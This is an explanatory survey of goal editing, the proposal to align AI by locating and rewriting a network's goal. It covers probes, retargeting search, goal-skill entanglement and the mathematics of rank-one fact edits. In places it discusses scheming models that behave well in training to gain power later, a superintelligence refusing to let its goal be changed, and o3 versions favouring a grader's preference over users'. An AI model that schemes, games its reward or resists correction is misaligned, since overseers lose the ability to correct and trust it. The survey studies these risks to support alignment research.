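# Controlling AI systems through interpretability when goals are entangled with capabilities

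## The proposal to edit an AI's goal directly

Goal editing is a proposed way to align an artificial intelligence, meaning to get it to pursue what its developers intend. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to find the part of a trained network that carries its goal, then rewrite that part and leave the rest alone. A goal, in this context, is whatever in a trained system makes it steer toward some outcomes over others across varied situations. A capability is competence that could serve many goals, such as planning, factual knowledge or the ability to write code. Whether researchers could change the goal and keep the capabilities depends on how the network stores the two.

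The proposal is attractive because developers don't write a neural network's goal by hand. They choose a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its behavior scores well. Quite different goals can produce the same high score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, with the same training score either way. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where the agent may navigate skillfully to the wrong place. An editor who could replace "red thing" with "door" inside the network would not need to retrain it and hope it learned the right goal.

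### Weights, activations and probes

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from a particular input. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello that is small enough to show how researchers work with both. The network learned to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone, without ever seeing a board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

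At each of its eight layers, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as 512 activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether these numbers encode the position on the board. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that reads some property from the network's activations. Their best probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty less than 2% of the time, but these probes were themselves small neural networks. Simpler, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time.

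The problem turned out to be the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), holding a disc of the opponent, or empty, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. A linear probe has one list of 512 numbers for each label on each square. It multiplies each number by the matching activation, adds up the results, and picks the label with the highest total. Each list is a direction in activation space, and pushing the activations along the direction for "mine" on a given square raises the total for that label.

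### Reading a representation and changing behavior

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. The network may still make no use of it. Nanda and colleagues note that probing is correlational, and they tested for causation by intervening. At every layer they replaced the activations *x* with

*x′ = x + αd*

where *d* is the direction for the desired label on one square and the coefficient *α* sets the size of the push. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the push and 0.10 with it. The moves followed the edited board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, uses Othello-GPT to separate three levels of evidence: behavioral (the network predicts legal moves), representational (a probe can recover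 the board) and mechanistic (editing the recovered board changes the moves).

Evidence at the second level often fails to carry over to the third. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations into thousands of simpler features and removed some of those that the probe relied on most. Removing features that the model's own answer was also sensitive to flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a starker case, in which researchers could read a state from a Gemma model's activations but could not control the model's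 behavior by steering along it. Editing what a probe reads may therefore change the probe's output but have very little effect on the model's behavior.

The Othello-GPT experiment also falls short of goal editing in two ways. First, the network was trained to make legal moves, whether or not they helped it win, so the intervention changed its representation of the board rather than a goal. Second, the intervention changed activations, which last for only one input, whereas giving a system a new goal permanently requires changing its weights.

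There is less evidence about goals themselves. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. In that study, a language model moved around a grid world, and probes recovered from the model a rough map with the agent's own position and the location it was supposed to reach.

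In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a list of programming sub-tasks with the first few already done. They located a set of attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text) whose output carried the next sub-task. They then replaced the activations that 250 of these heads read from the task list with the corresponding activations from a different prompt. The model went on to write code for the other prompt's sub-task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts asked for different programming languages. The swap changed the model's target while preserving its coding skill, which resembles goal editing on a small scale. However, the target was a line that the user had typed, and the experiments suggest that the model keeps re-reading it from the prompt instead of holding it in one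 lasting state. A tendency to seek outcomes that no prompt mentions would have to come from the weights, which the swap did not change.

A smaller set of 122 heads was enough to keep the model on task when Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked nearly all the other heads in the upper layers from reading the task. But when they blocked only those 122, performance barely dropped, because other heads carried the information too. Someone editing a goal could therefore change one set of components that carries it and miss others.

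Some researchers doubt that goals can be found in a network's weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly. However, the experiment is a weak test of goal editing. Its networks only sorted points into two groups, so they did no planning that an edit could redirect. Raw weights are also about the hardest place to look for a goal, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. An editor would work from activations and check each guess by intervening on the network.

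### Retargeting the search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the plainest version of this proposal, called "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth complained that people tend to lay out a complicated alignment scheme and then remark that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, and argued that with tools that good, one could skip the scheme and align the AI directly.

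The proposal needs two assumptions. The first is that the network contains a usable concept of what the developers want it to aim at, such as human values, the user's intent, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the structure of the world favors certain ways of summarizing it, so that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, illustrates the idea with a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help either a human or a superintelligent observer predict anything.

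The second assumption is that the network runs a general-purpose search. In a companion post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth defines this as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. A route planner is a narrow example. The program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also find one to Sacramento if the user changes the destination. Such a search is retargetable because the same process works for a new goal. Researchers dispute whether trained networks contain such a search.

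Given both assumptions, the method is to find the network's internal concept of the chosen target, find the search process, and rewire the search to use that concept as its goal.

If this worked, it would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, which is making the objective a trained system actually pursues match the one its developers trained it on. The maze agent that heads for red things is an example of this failure. Retargeting would set the internal objective directly, regardless of what training instilled. Developers would still face the outer alignment problem of specifying an objective that matches what they really want. For this reason, Wentworth doubts the strategy is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and would prefer a target that fails gracefully.

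Wentworth also expects the steps to be messier in practice. For the first step, developers would probably have to build the target out of the network's own concepts, since it may not contain a ready-made one. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still only partly formed, so that the system didn't become misaligned before they edited it. Some targets may be much easier to express than others, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier than "human values".

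The first assumption has also drawn objections. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) accepts that an AI may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but warns that these could be very fuzzy. A commenter on *The Plan* argues that concepts such as love or humor may depend on how a human mind is built, and so come naturally to people but not to an AI. Wentworth's update still ends with retargeting the search, and it names understanding natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. Wentworth replies that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes would fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That last claim is doubtful, since much of what people do runs on habit and impulse and they can still be dangerous.

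### Goal slots and entanglement

Retargeting assumes that an AI has what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls clean goal-directedness. Such an AI consists of a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its model of the world, its reasoning and its other skills. Changing what is in the slot smoothly redirects the engine to the new goal. Much discussion of AI alignment takes this picture for granted. In a messy system, purposeful behavior emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different circumstances set off, so it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith treats the difference as a spectrum and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle, because they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks but also act on impulse without having decided to.

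To illustrate how values and capabilities can mix, Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal causes. Fred does not care about animals and loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be distracted by his horror and will handle the animals more gently than the job demands. Bob's compassion is part of both what he values and how he performs, so an editor would have trouble changing one without the other.

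Thane Ruthenis, another writer on alignment, has offered a working definition of a goal that makes this contrast measurable in principle. A goal is the smallest set of parameters (weights, in a neural network) that must change for the system to pursue something meaningfully different without losing any capability. Ruthenis compares a construction company with a ball resting at the edge of an upturned cone. The company will build a very different house if someone gives it new blueprints, but the ball will come to rest somewhere else only if someone reshapes the whole cone. A network with a clean goal slot is like the company, and a network that amounts to a large lookup table is like the cone. Other systems fall in between, with goals that can shift in a few directions without losing capability but not in others. The smallest set depends on how one counts, because an edit that slightly changes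 millions of weights may still be a movement along a single direction in weight space.

A goal is entangled with capability when no such set exists, so that no available change to the goal leaves capability roughly intact. Entanglement comes in degrees. At one extreme, the editor can replace the goal without losing any capability, and at the other, every change of goal wrecks the system. Most of the interesting cases presumably fall in between, where changing the goal loses some skill and the question is how much. The degree of entanglement also depends on the tools available, since better ones may find a less damaging edit to the same network.

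Editing the goal of an entangled network could go wrong in two ways. The weights that carry the goal may also support other skills, which the edit would then damage. Or the goal may be spread over many local heuristics, and the edit would reach only some of them, leaving the system to pursue its old goal in some situations. If the maze agent has one routine for corridors and another for open rooms, both drawing it toward red things, an edit based only on its behavior in corridors would leave it seeking red things in open rooms. Developers who cannot edit the goal cleanly can instead add a fixed steering vector to the activations whenever the model runs, intervene only when an internal signal triggers it, or shape which goals the model acquires during training.

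## Why training might mix goals with skills

The main argument for expecting training to entangle goals with skills is about the amount of computation required. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made it in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search.

### Search and heuristics

Shah gave two reasons to doubt that trained networks will contain a search that someone could retarget. First, the idea that they will is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and people know too little about intelligence to give it much credence. Second, search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the hard part is mostly coming up with those few candidates. If the part that proposes plans has adapted to the old goal and someone changes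 only the final comparison, the model will still be choosing among plans suited to the old goal.

Wentworth replied that this describes guess-and-check, which is not how good search algorithms work. A standard example is A*, a route-finding algorithm that gives each place *n* on a possible route the score

*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

where *g(n)* is the distance traveled so far and *h(n)* is an estimate of the distance still to go. The algorithm explores the places with the lowest scores first. The estimate *h* is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides the search so that it can skip most of the map. Shah thought A* made the problem worse, because the estimate concerns one particular destination. An editor would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and Shah expects powerful systems to need far more specialized heuristics than A* uses today.

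Wentworth had two answers. The first is that general methods exist for producing heuristics, and the best understood is to relax the problem. The searcher ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a reasonable guide to which passage to try first. The second answer is that many heuristics depend on the environment and very little on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot before settling anything else, whether they are planning a grocery trip, a meeting or a vacation. Wentworth attributes this to constraints that nearly all goals in an environment share, such as the laws of physics and limited time and money.

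Much of this disagreement depends on how a network stores *h*. If the network computes the estimate from whatever goal it has, as with straight-line distance, it can compute one for a new goal in the same way. If training has left it with something more like a memorized table of distances to Seattle, the table won't help it get to Sacramento. Wentworth's examples show that heuristics of the first kind exist, but they don't show that training is more likely to produce them than the second kind.

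Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a single search for a single goal. Since that goal never varies, gradient descent (the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training) would favor shortcuts that serve it alone. In the other, the search is a subroutine, and the rest of the system sets its target. Wentworth had the second design in mind, but Shah asked what retargeting would mean there, since another part of the system keeps setting new targets. Wentworth answered that a good search calls itself on smaller problems, as when a route planner looking for a way to Seattle first looks for a way to Sacramento. He would leave those inner calls as they are and change only the goal of the outermost call, which sets the overall problem.

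Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and that the efficiency objection does not clearly apply to it, but expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, but said the result would pursue its target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person, because most people rely mostly on cached habits. This is a significant concession because those habits contain much of a person's competence.

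Wentworth argues for general search on the grounds that training tends to find compact solutions, and one general search takes fewer parameters than many special-purpose routines. In the comments on Wentworth's companion post, Ivan Vendrov objected that ordinary training favors weights of small magnitude, which is different from favoring short programs. If networks were so compact, Vendrov argued, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 ten- to a hundredfold, but as of 2022 performance collapsed after about a twofold reduction. Vendrov also noted that the argument about a search calling itself applies only to networks with internal loops, and transformers, the design behind most language models, don't have them. Even so, Vendrov became more inclined to expect something like the search algorithm A* inside trained systems.

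Language models have since gained a loop of sorts, because they write out long chains of reasoning and read them back. A critic raised this with Shah after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Shah replied that getting better answers by thinking longer is very different from having an explicit goal that someone could rewrite, and still seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would have such a goal. Neither side has measured what training favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that qualitative arguments dominate this area, and proposes a way to quantify which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

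### Retargeting a chess engine

Another commenter in the same discussion gave the example of Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess engines, which combines search with knowledge specific to winning. Suppose someone instead wanted it to have as many pawns as possible on the board after move 40. The commenter's original target was the largest number of pawns the engine ever has, but that is trivial because a player starts with eight and can't gain any.

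The rules for generating legal moves would carry over unchanged. So would most of the tree search, which plays out moves and replies and discards lines that a competent opponent would never allow. (It assumes that the opponent wants the opposite of what the engine wants, so it would misjudge an opponent who was still simply trying to win.)

Stockfish can't play every line to the end of the game, so at some depth it has to estimate how good the position is, which it does with a neural network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained this network on the evaluations of millions of positions. Those evaluations measured how favorable each position was for winning, so the old goal is now present throughout the network's weights. The network would still favor giving up three pawns for a mating attack, or rushing a pawn to the far side of the board to become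 a queen, which costs the player a pawn. The engine's endgame tables would also be useless until someone recomputed them for the new target. They list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play by both sides, and programmers compute them by working backwards from checkmate.

The retargeted engine could easily count pawns, but it would be unable to predict which positions will still have pawns twenty moves later. The commenter expected that acquiring this ability would take "an entirely parallel learning process."

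The Fairy-Stockfish project has tried something close to this experiment by applying Stockfish's search to many chess variants and related board games, with little tuning for each. According to its *Playing strength* page, the engine usually plays at master level even in user-made variants it has never encountered. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it rates about 2700 with a handwritten evaluation and about 3800 with a trained network. With a gap that large, the stronger player should take more than 99% of the points.

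The search therefore transfers well and brings real competence, but superhuman play in shogi depends on learning a new evaluation. Stockfish is probably a favorable case for retargeting because its programmers wrote the search and the evaluation as separate code, whereas a trained network might not keep them apart. However, a new variant often changes the pieces and rules as well as the objective, which makes it a harder test than changing the goal alone.

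Whether this loss of skill matters depends on the competition. The commenter thought it would matter even under moderate pressure, and compared a retargeted AI to someone limited to an older machine-learning method while rivals use deep learning. Another participant replied that if the tools were good enough, developers could retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. That plan would require every developer of a powerful system to cooperate, including those who would gain an advantage by refusing.

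### Messy minds

Carlsmith's account of messy goal-directedness gives a further reason to expect a mixture. The need to cope with many different environments favors explicit reasoning about goals, but local rules of thumb are favored when a system must act quickly and well in a familiar environment. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would mislead them in cryptocurrency trading. Because every mind has limited resources and meets a limited range of situations, Carlsmith expects AIs at human level, and even somewhat above it, to keep relying on such rules to some extent.

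Mixing goals with skills would also hinder scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only to gain power later. A small adjustment to the weights couldn't turn an honest model into a schemer whose existing skills all immediately serve the new goal. Training would have to rework its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention too. A schemer might also do worse at the training tasks, as the animal advocate does at the factory farm despite his best efforts, and training would then tend to select against it. Carlsmith is tentative about this point, since spies can work effectively for governments they despise and many people do a job well just for the money. If it holds, the entanglement that makes a model's goals hard to edit also gives some protection against unwanted changes to them.

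Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. He expects the first minds that people build to be a tangle of kludges, with no distinct goal that the rest of the mind serves. What such a mind ends up pursuing will depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts as it reflects on itself. Soares thinks most of the alignment problem is getting powerful cognition to aim stably at anything, rather than choosing the target. He does expect a strongly superintelligent AI to have organized itself around a particular goal, perhaps even with a clean internal separation, but by then it will not let anyone change that goal. On this view, developers would lose access to the AI before it had a distinct goal they could edit.

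Soares wrote this to clear up a misunderstanding and did not argue for it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, questioned both parts of it. If an AI's kludges mostly push toward some outcome, Byrnes sees no strong reason to think either that reflection will preserve that aim or that it won't. Byrnes also doesn't accept that a superintelligence must settle on one particular goal to be stable. Both researchers are very pessimistic about AIs that come out of naive training, and they differ mainly over more carefully designed systems.

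### The current task and the lasting goal

Typing a new request into a language model changes only its current task, so the fact that users can redirect models this way doesn't show that goals are separate from skills. A lasting goal is what a system pursues from one task to the next, whether or not anyone mentions it, and a network could have a slot for the current task without having one for a lasting goal. A commenter replying to Soares made a similar distinction, arguing that a slot for the current subgoal is a natural design because it lets the parts of a mind coordinate, while a slot for a fixed, top-level goal rarely works in practice.

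Language models do appear to have something like a task slot, which they fill from the prompt, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found when they switched a coding model to a different sub-task. This slot should be easy to change because the task is different in almost every training example, so training rewards a model for accepting any task that arrives in the usual form. A lasting goal doesn't vary in this way, and a model gains nothing in training from being able to replace it. Shah's point about a search with one fixed objective applies to such a goal, so the same network could have a clean task slot and a thoroughly entangled lasting goal.

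Wentworth's evidence from humans has the same limitation. Wentworth's companion post lists jobs that one acquaintance had to do over a couple of years, including building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can evidently take on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't follow that an employer could change what an employee wants out of life or why they took the job.

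A scheming model might accept each new task and do it well because this serves some aim of its own. Rewriting the task would not change that aim. Shah agreed in the later discussion that near-future systems will be easy to redirect through their prompts, but said that if this continued all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. Goal editing is a plan for the case where alignment does turn out to be a problem.

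*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows tendencies from training competing with a task in the prompt. The researchers instructed GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square. When they added a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This tendency is hardly a lasting goal, but it presumably comes from the weights, and moving the goal square would not remove it.

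Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have looked for a lasting aim more directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions acted on the grader's preference more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training doesn't always instill the aim. The test also detects the aim only through behavior, so even after a positive result, someone editing the model would not know which weights to change.

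### Whether there is a goal to find

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about which goal a network has. The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard deny this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Besides the experiment on 1,000 small networks, they offer several conceptual arguments. The same behavior can fit more than one goal, as when a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Very different mechanisms can also produce the same goal-directed behavior, so a probe that detects a goal in one system may fail in another. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that reliably searches for cheese may represent it only as something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a certain way of modeling a system fits it, not an objective property of the system. They prefer to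 study agents' behavior in realistic simulations, but accept that measuring goals can still be a useful heuristic.

If these arguments are right, an editor may be looking for something that isn't there, but some of them are stronger objections to editing than others. The mouse is much like the maze agent that seeks red things instead of doors. Someone can test what it is after by offering it something yellow that is not cheese, and an editor would want to change whatever in the network produces its choice. The variety of possible mechanisms is a problem for a universal goal detector, but an editor has to understand only one network. The tennis example is a more serious problem for editing, because an editor who can't tell which of several descriptions is correct can't predict what the edited system will do in situations where those descriptions imply different behavior.

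The grid-world researchers cite Rajcic and Søgaard and agree that behavior alone can't settle what an agent's goal is, so they compared behavior with what the agent seems to believe. They used probes to decode a map of the grid from the model, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore probably errors about where things were. The network's internals gave evidence about whether the agent was pursuing its goal, which is more than Rajcic and Søgaard's position would lead one to expect.

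Editing a goal, however, requires more than being able to read it in the model's activations. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced activations to move the agent or the goal square in the model's representation. This changed the model's choices only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions in the text where the probes had read the map, had no effect, even though the prompt stated the goal in plain words.

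## What an edit costs when goals and skills share weights

An editor who has found the weights that encode a goal still has to choose how to change them. Simple mathematics shows how the change could damage the system's skills, or alter the goal in one situation but not in others. The worked examples use made-up numbers, so they illustrate how these failures could happen but are not evidence that they do.

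### The cheapest way to move a goal

Suppose researchers can measure a goal with a single number, such as how strongly the maze agent prefers doors to red things. An edit is a list *d* of changes, one for each weight. A small edit changes the goal measure by about *g·d*, where *g* lists how strongly the measure responds to each weight. The dot means multiplying the two lists' matching entries and adding the results.

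Researchers can measure capability with a loss, a number that falls as the system gets better at some set of tasks. Training lowers the loss, so a well-trained network sits near the bottom of a valley. The ground there is almost level, and the damage from an edit depends on how sharply the valley curves upward. A small edit raises the loss by about

*½ dᵀHd*

where *H*, the Hessian, is a square table of numbers that records the curvature. In the simplest case the weights don't interact and each has its own curvature. The expression then means squaring the change to each weight, multiplying by that weight's curvature, adding up the results and halving the total. Doubling an edit therefore quadruples the damage.

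The editor wants to move the goal measure by some amount *t* with as little damage as possible. At the best edit, shifting some of the work from one weight to another can't save anything, so a little more goal movement must cost the same whichever weight supplies it. In symbols, *Hd* must be a multiple of *g*. Together with the requirement that *g·d = t*, this gives the edit

*d = t H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g)*

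where *H⁻¹* is the inverse of *H*. It makes the edit small where capability is sensitive and large where it isn't. Substituting this edit into the expression for damage gives the lowest possible cost:

*t² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g)*

For example, take a network with two weights and *H* = diag(100, 1), so capability is a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. The goal depends on both, with *g* = (0.8, 0.6). Moving along *g*, the direction in which the goal measure changes fastest, shifts the weights by 0.8*t* and 0.6*t* and reduces capability by about 32.2*t*², nearly all of it from the first weight. The best edit shifts the first weight by only 0.02*t* and the second by 1.64*t*, and reduces capability by about 1.36*t*². This edit changes the weights more but does about a twenty-fourth of the damage. Changing only the second weight would do almost as well, at 1.39*t*².

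The result is very different if the goal depends mostly or entirely on the sensitive weight:

| Goal direction *g* | Edit along *g* | Edit to the second weight only | Best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 32.2*t*² | 1.39*t*² | 1.36*t*² |
| (0.995, 0.1) | 49.5*t*² | 50*t*² | 25.1*t*² |
| (1, 0) | 50*t*² | impossible | 50*t*² |

With *g* = (0.8, 0.6), the goal and the capability overlap, but an editor who knows *H* can avoid almost all the damage that a cruder edit would cause. With *g* = (1, 0), any edit that moves the goal by *t* has to change the first weight by *t*, which does at least 50*t*² of damage. Better interpretability tools would help in the first case but not in the second, where no less damaging edit exists. In the middle row, the best edit halves the damage but has to change the second weight by about 5*t*, and an edit that leaves the first weight unchanged is no better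 than the obvious one.

### How much overlap a better edit could cure

Real networks have billions of weights, which gives an editor far more ways to change a goal without damaging skills. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that a trained network's loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. Damage to skills would be unavoidable only if the goal depended solely on the sharp directions, which would be a strange coincidence if goals and skills were unrelated.

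A direction's flatness is probably related to its effect on the goal, though. A direction may be flat because moving along it hardly changes the network's behavior, in which case it won't change the goal either. The goal may also be part of what made the network score well. If the maze agent gets to red doors quickly because redness attracts it, then weakening that attraction will raise a loss based on how quickly it reaches them, unless the edit also adds an equally strong attraction to doors.

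Some evidence from language models suggests that important directions in weight space serve several purposes. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked in five open models for directions that carry safety. Safety is a broad behavioral tendency, so it is only a stand-in for a goal. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training and picked out the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the models further, on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. With math training, this part improved math more than a random part of equal size did, but with training on harmful answers, it also made the models more harmful.

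Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the supposed safety directions. They trained on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update that lay in those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy, and it fell more than when they deleted random directions. Any update in the supposed safety directions seems to have a large effect on behavior, whatever its purpose. This natural way of separating safety from skill therefore fails, but another might work, because the researchers chose directions by how far safety training had moved the weights and didn't account for how much each direction mattered to capability.

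### Why an edit might change only some situations

The second predicted failure comes from how a network layer uses its weights. A layer multiplies an incoming pattern of activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce an output *Wx*. Suppose an editor wants the output for one pattern *k*, which might be the maze agent's activations in a corridor, to change by *r*. The simplest way is to add the matrix *rkᵀ/(k·k)* to the weights. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because it is built from a single pair of vectors. On any other input *x*, the output changes by

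*r (k·x)/(k·k)*

The fraction measures how much *x* overlaps with *k*. It equals 1 when the two are the same, so the edit works exactly as intended on the pattern it was made for.

Suppose the overlap is 0.9 for a rephrasing of the same input, 0.1 for the same goal in a new setting, and 0.05 for an unrelated task. The rephrasing gets 90% of the intended change, so the edit looks robust when tested with reworded prompts. The new setting gets only 10%, so the system keeps pursuing its old goal there. The unrelated task gets 5%, which may be too little to notice.

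Making the edit ten times as strong would deliver the full change in the new setting, but it would also change the output for the original input by ten times the intended amount and for the unrelated task by half the intended amount. A second edit made for the new setting would work better, but the editor would have to know that the setting exists, and each further edit would affect the unrelated task a little more. If 20 edits with separate patterns each have an overlap of 0.05 with that task and all change its output in the same direction, together they change it by as much as one full edit. If their directions are unrelated, the changes partly cancel, and it takes 100 edits to produce about half that change. Edits that are all meant to replace one goal with another could well change the output in the same direction.

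The unwanted changes disappear only if the patterns don't overlap. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes a matrix of this kind as a memory that stores pairs of patterns and outputs. Recall is perfect when the patterns all have length one and are at right angles to each other. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand such patterns, but a language model has to respond to far more.

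### Editing facts with ROME

Rank-one edits are best known for changing facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They scrambled the model's input for the words "Space Needle" so that it lost the answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most important early activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

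To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the average pattern *k* that the name produces across a set of short texts. It then searches for an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes one weight matrix so that *k* produces *v*. The new matrix is

*W + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

where *r = v − Wk* is the change the output needs, and *C* records which patterns are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit turns away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

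This is the same formula as for the least damaging edit. If the capability to preserve is the layer's output on ordinary text, then *C* replaces the curvature *H* and *k* replaces *g*. The overlap of another input *x* with *k* becomes *(kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)*, so the same calculation determines both how much damage the edit does and how far its effect spreads.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But facts are convenient to edit because the name of a fact's subject supplies the pattern *k*. A goal can affect behavior in situations that have no word or object in common, so an editor might need many patterns and have no list of them.

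An edit to a fact in one language can fail to carry over to others. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and measured the overlap with the same facts in other languages. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average overlap was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. With a later editing method, AlphaEdit, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Chinese, Hindi and Urdu.

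Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same fact similarly across languages. The overlap rose to 0.858 for German and to between 0.517 and 0.618 for the others. After this retraining, the success rate of ROME edits rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, but it hardly changed in Hindi and fell from 73% to 61% in German. The retraining also lowered the model's score on a language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points.

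This happens because overlap controls only how much of the change *r* reaches another input, and *r* may be the wrong change for that input. Editing a fact directly in the other language would have produced a change that lay mostly in a direction the English edit could not supply. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced this mismatch only slightly. Edits to goals could have the same problem. An edit that redirects the maze agent in corridors might also change its behavior in open rooms without turning it toward doors.

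### Protecting skills from repeated edits

ROME's small side effects build up when researchers make thousands of edits to one model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by allowing only edits that leave the model's existing knowledge untouched. They collected the patterns that 100,000 facts from Wikipedia produce in a layer into a matrix *K₀*. They then calculated a projector *P*, a matrix that strips out of an edit *Δ* every part that would act on those patterns, so that

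*ΔPK₀ = 0*

The remaining directions form the null space of the stored knowledge. In the two-weight example, this would be like editing only the second weight if capability did not depend on it at all.

In practice almost every direction gets some use, so Fang and colleagues set a threshold and treated any direction below it as empty. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of edited facts, compared with 64.4% for ROME. But the protection was far from complete, since the model's score on neighboring facts, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

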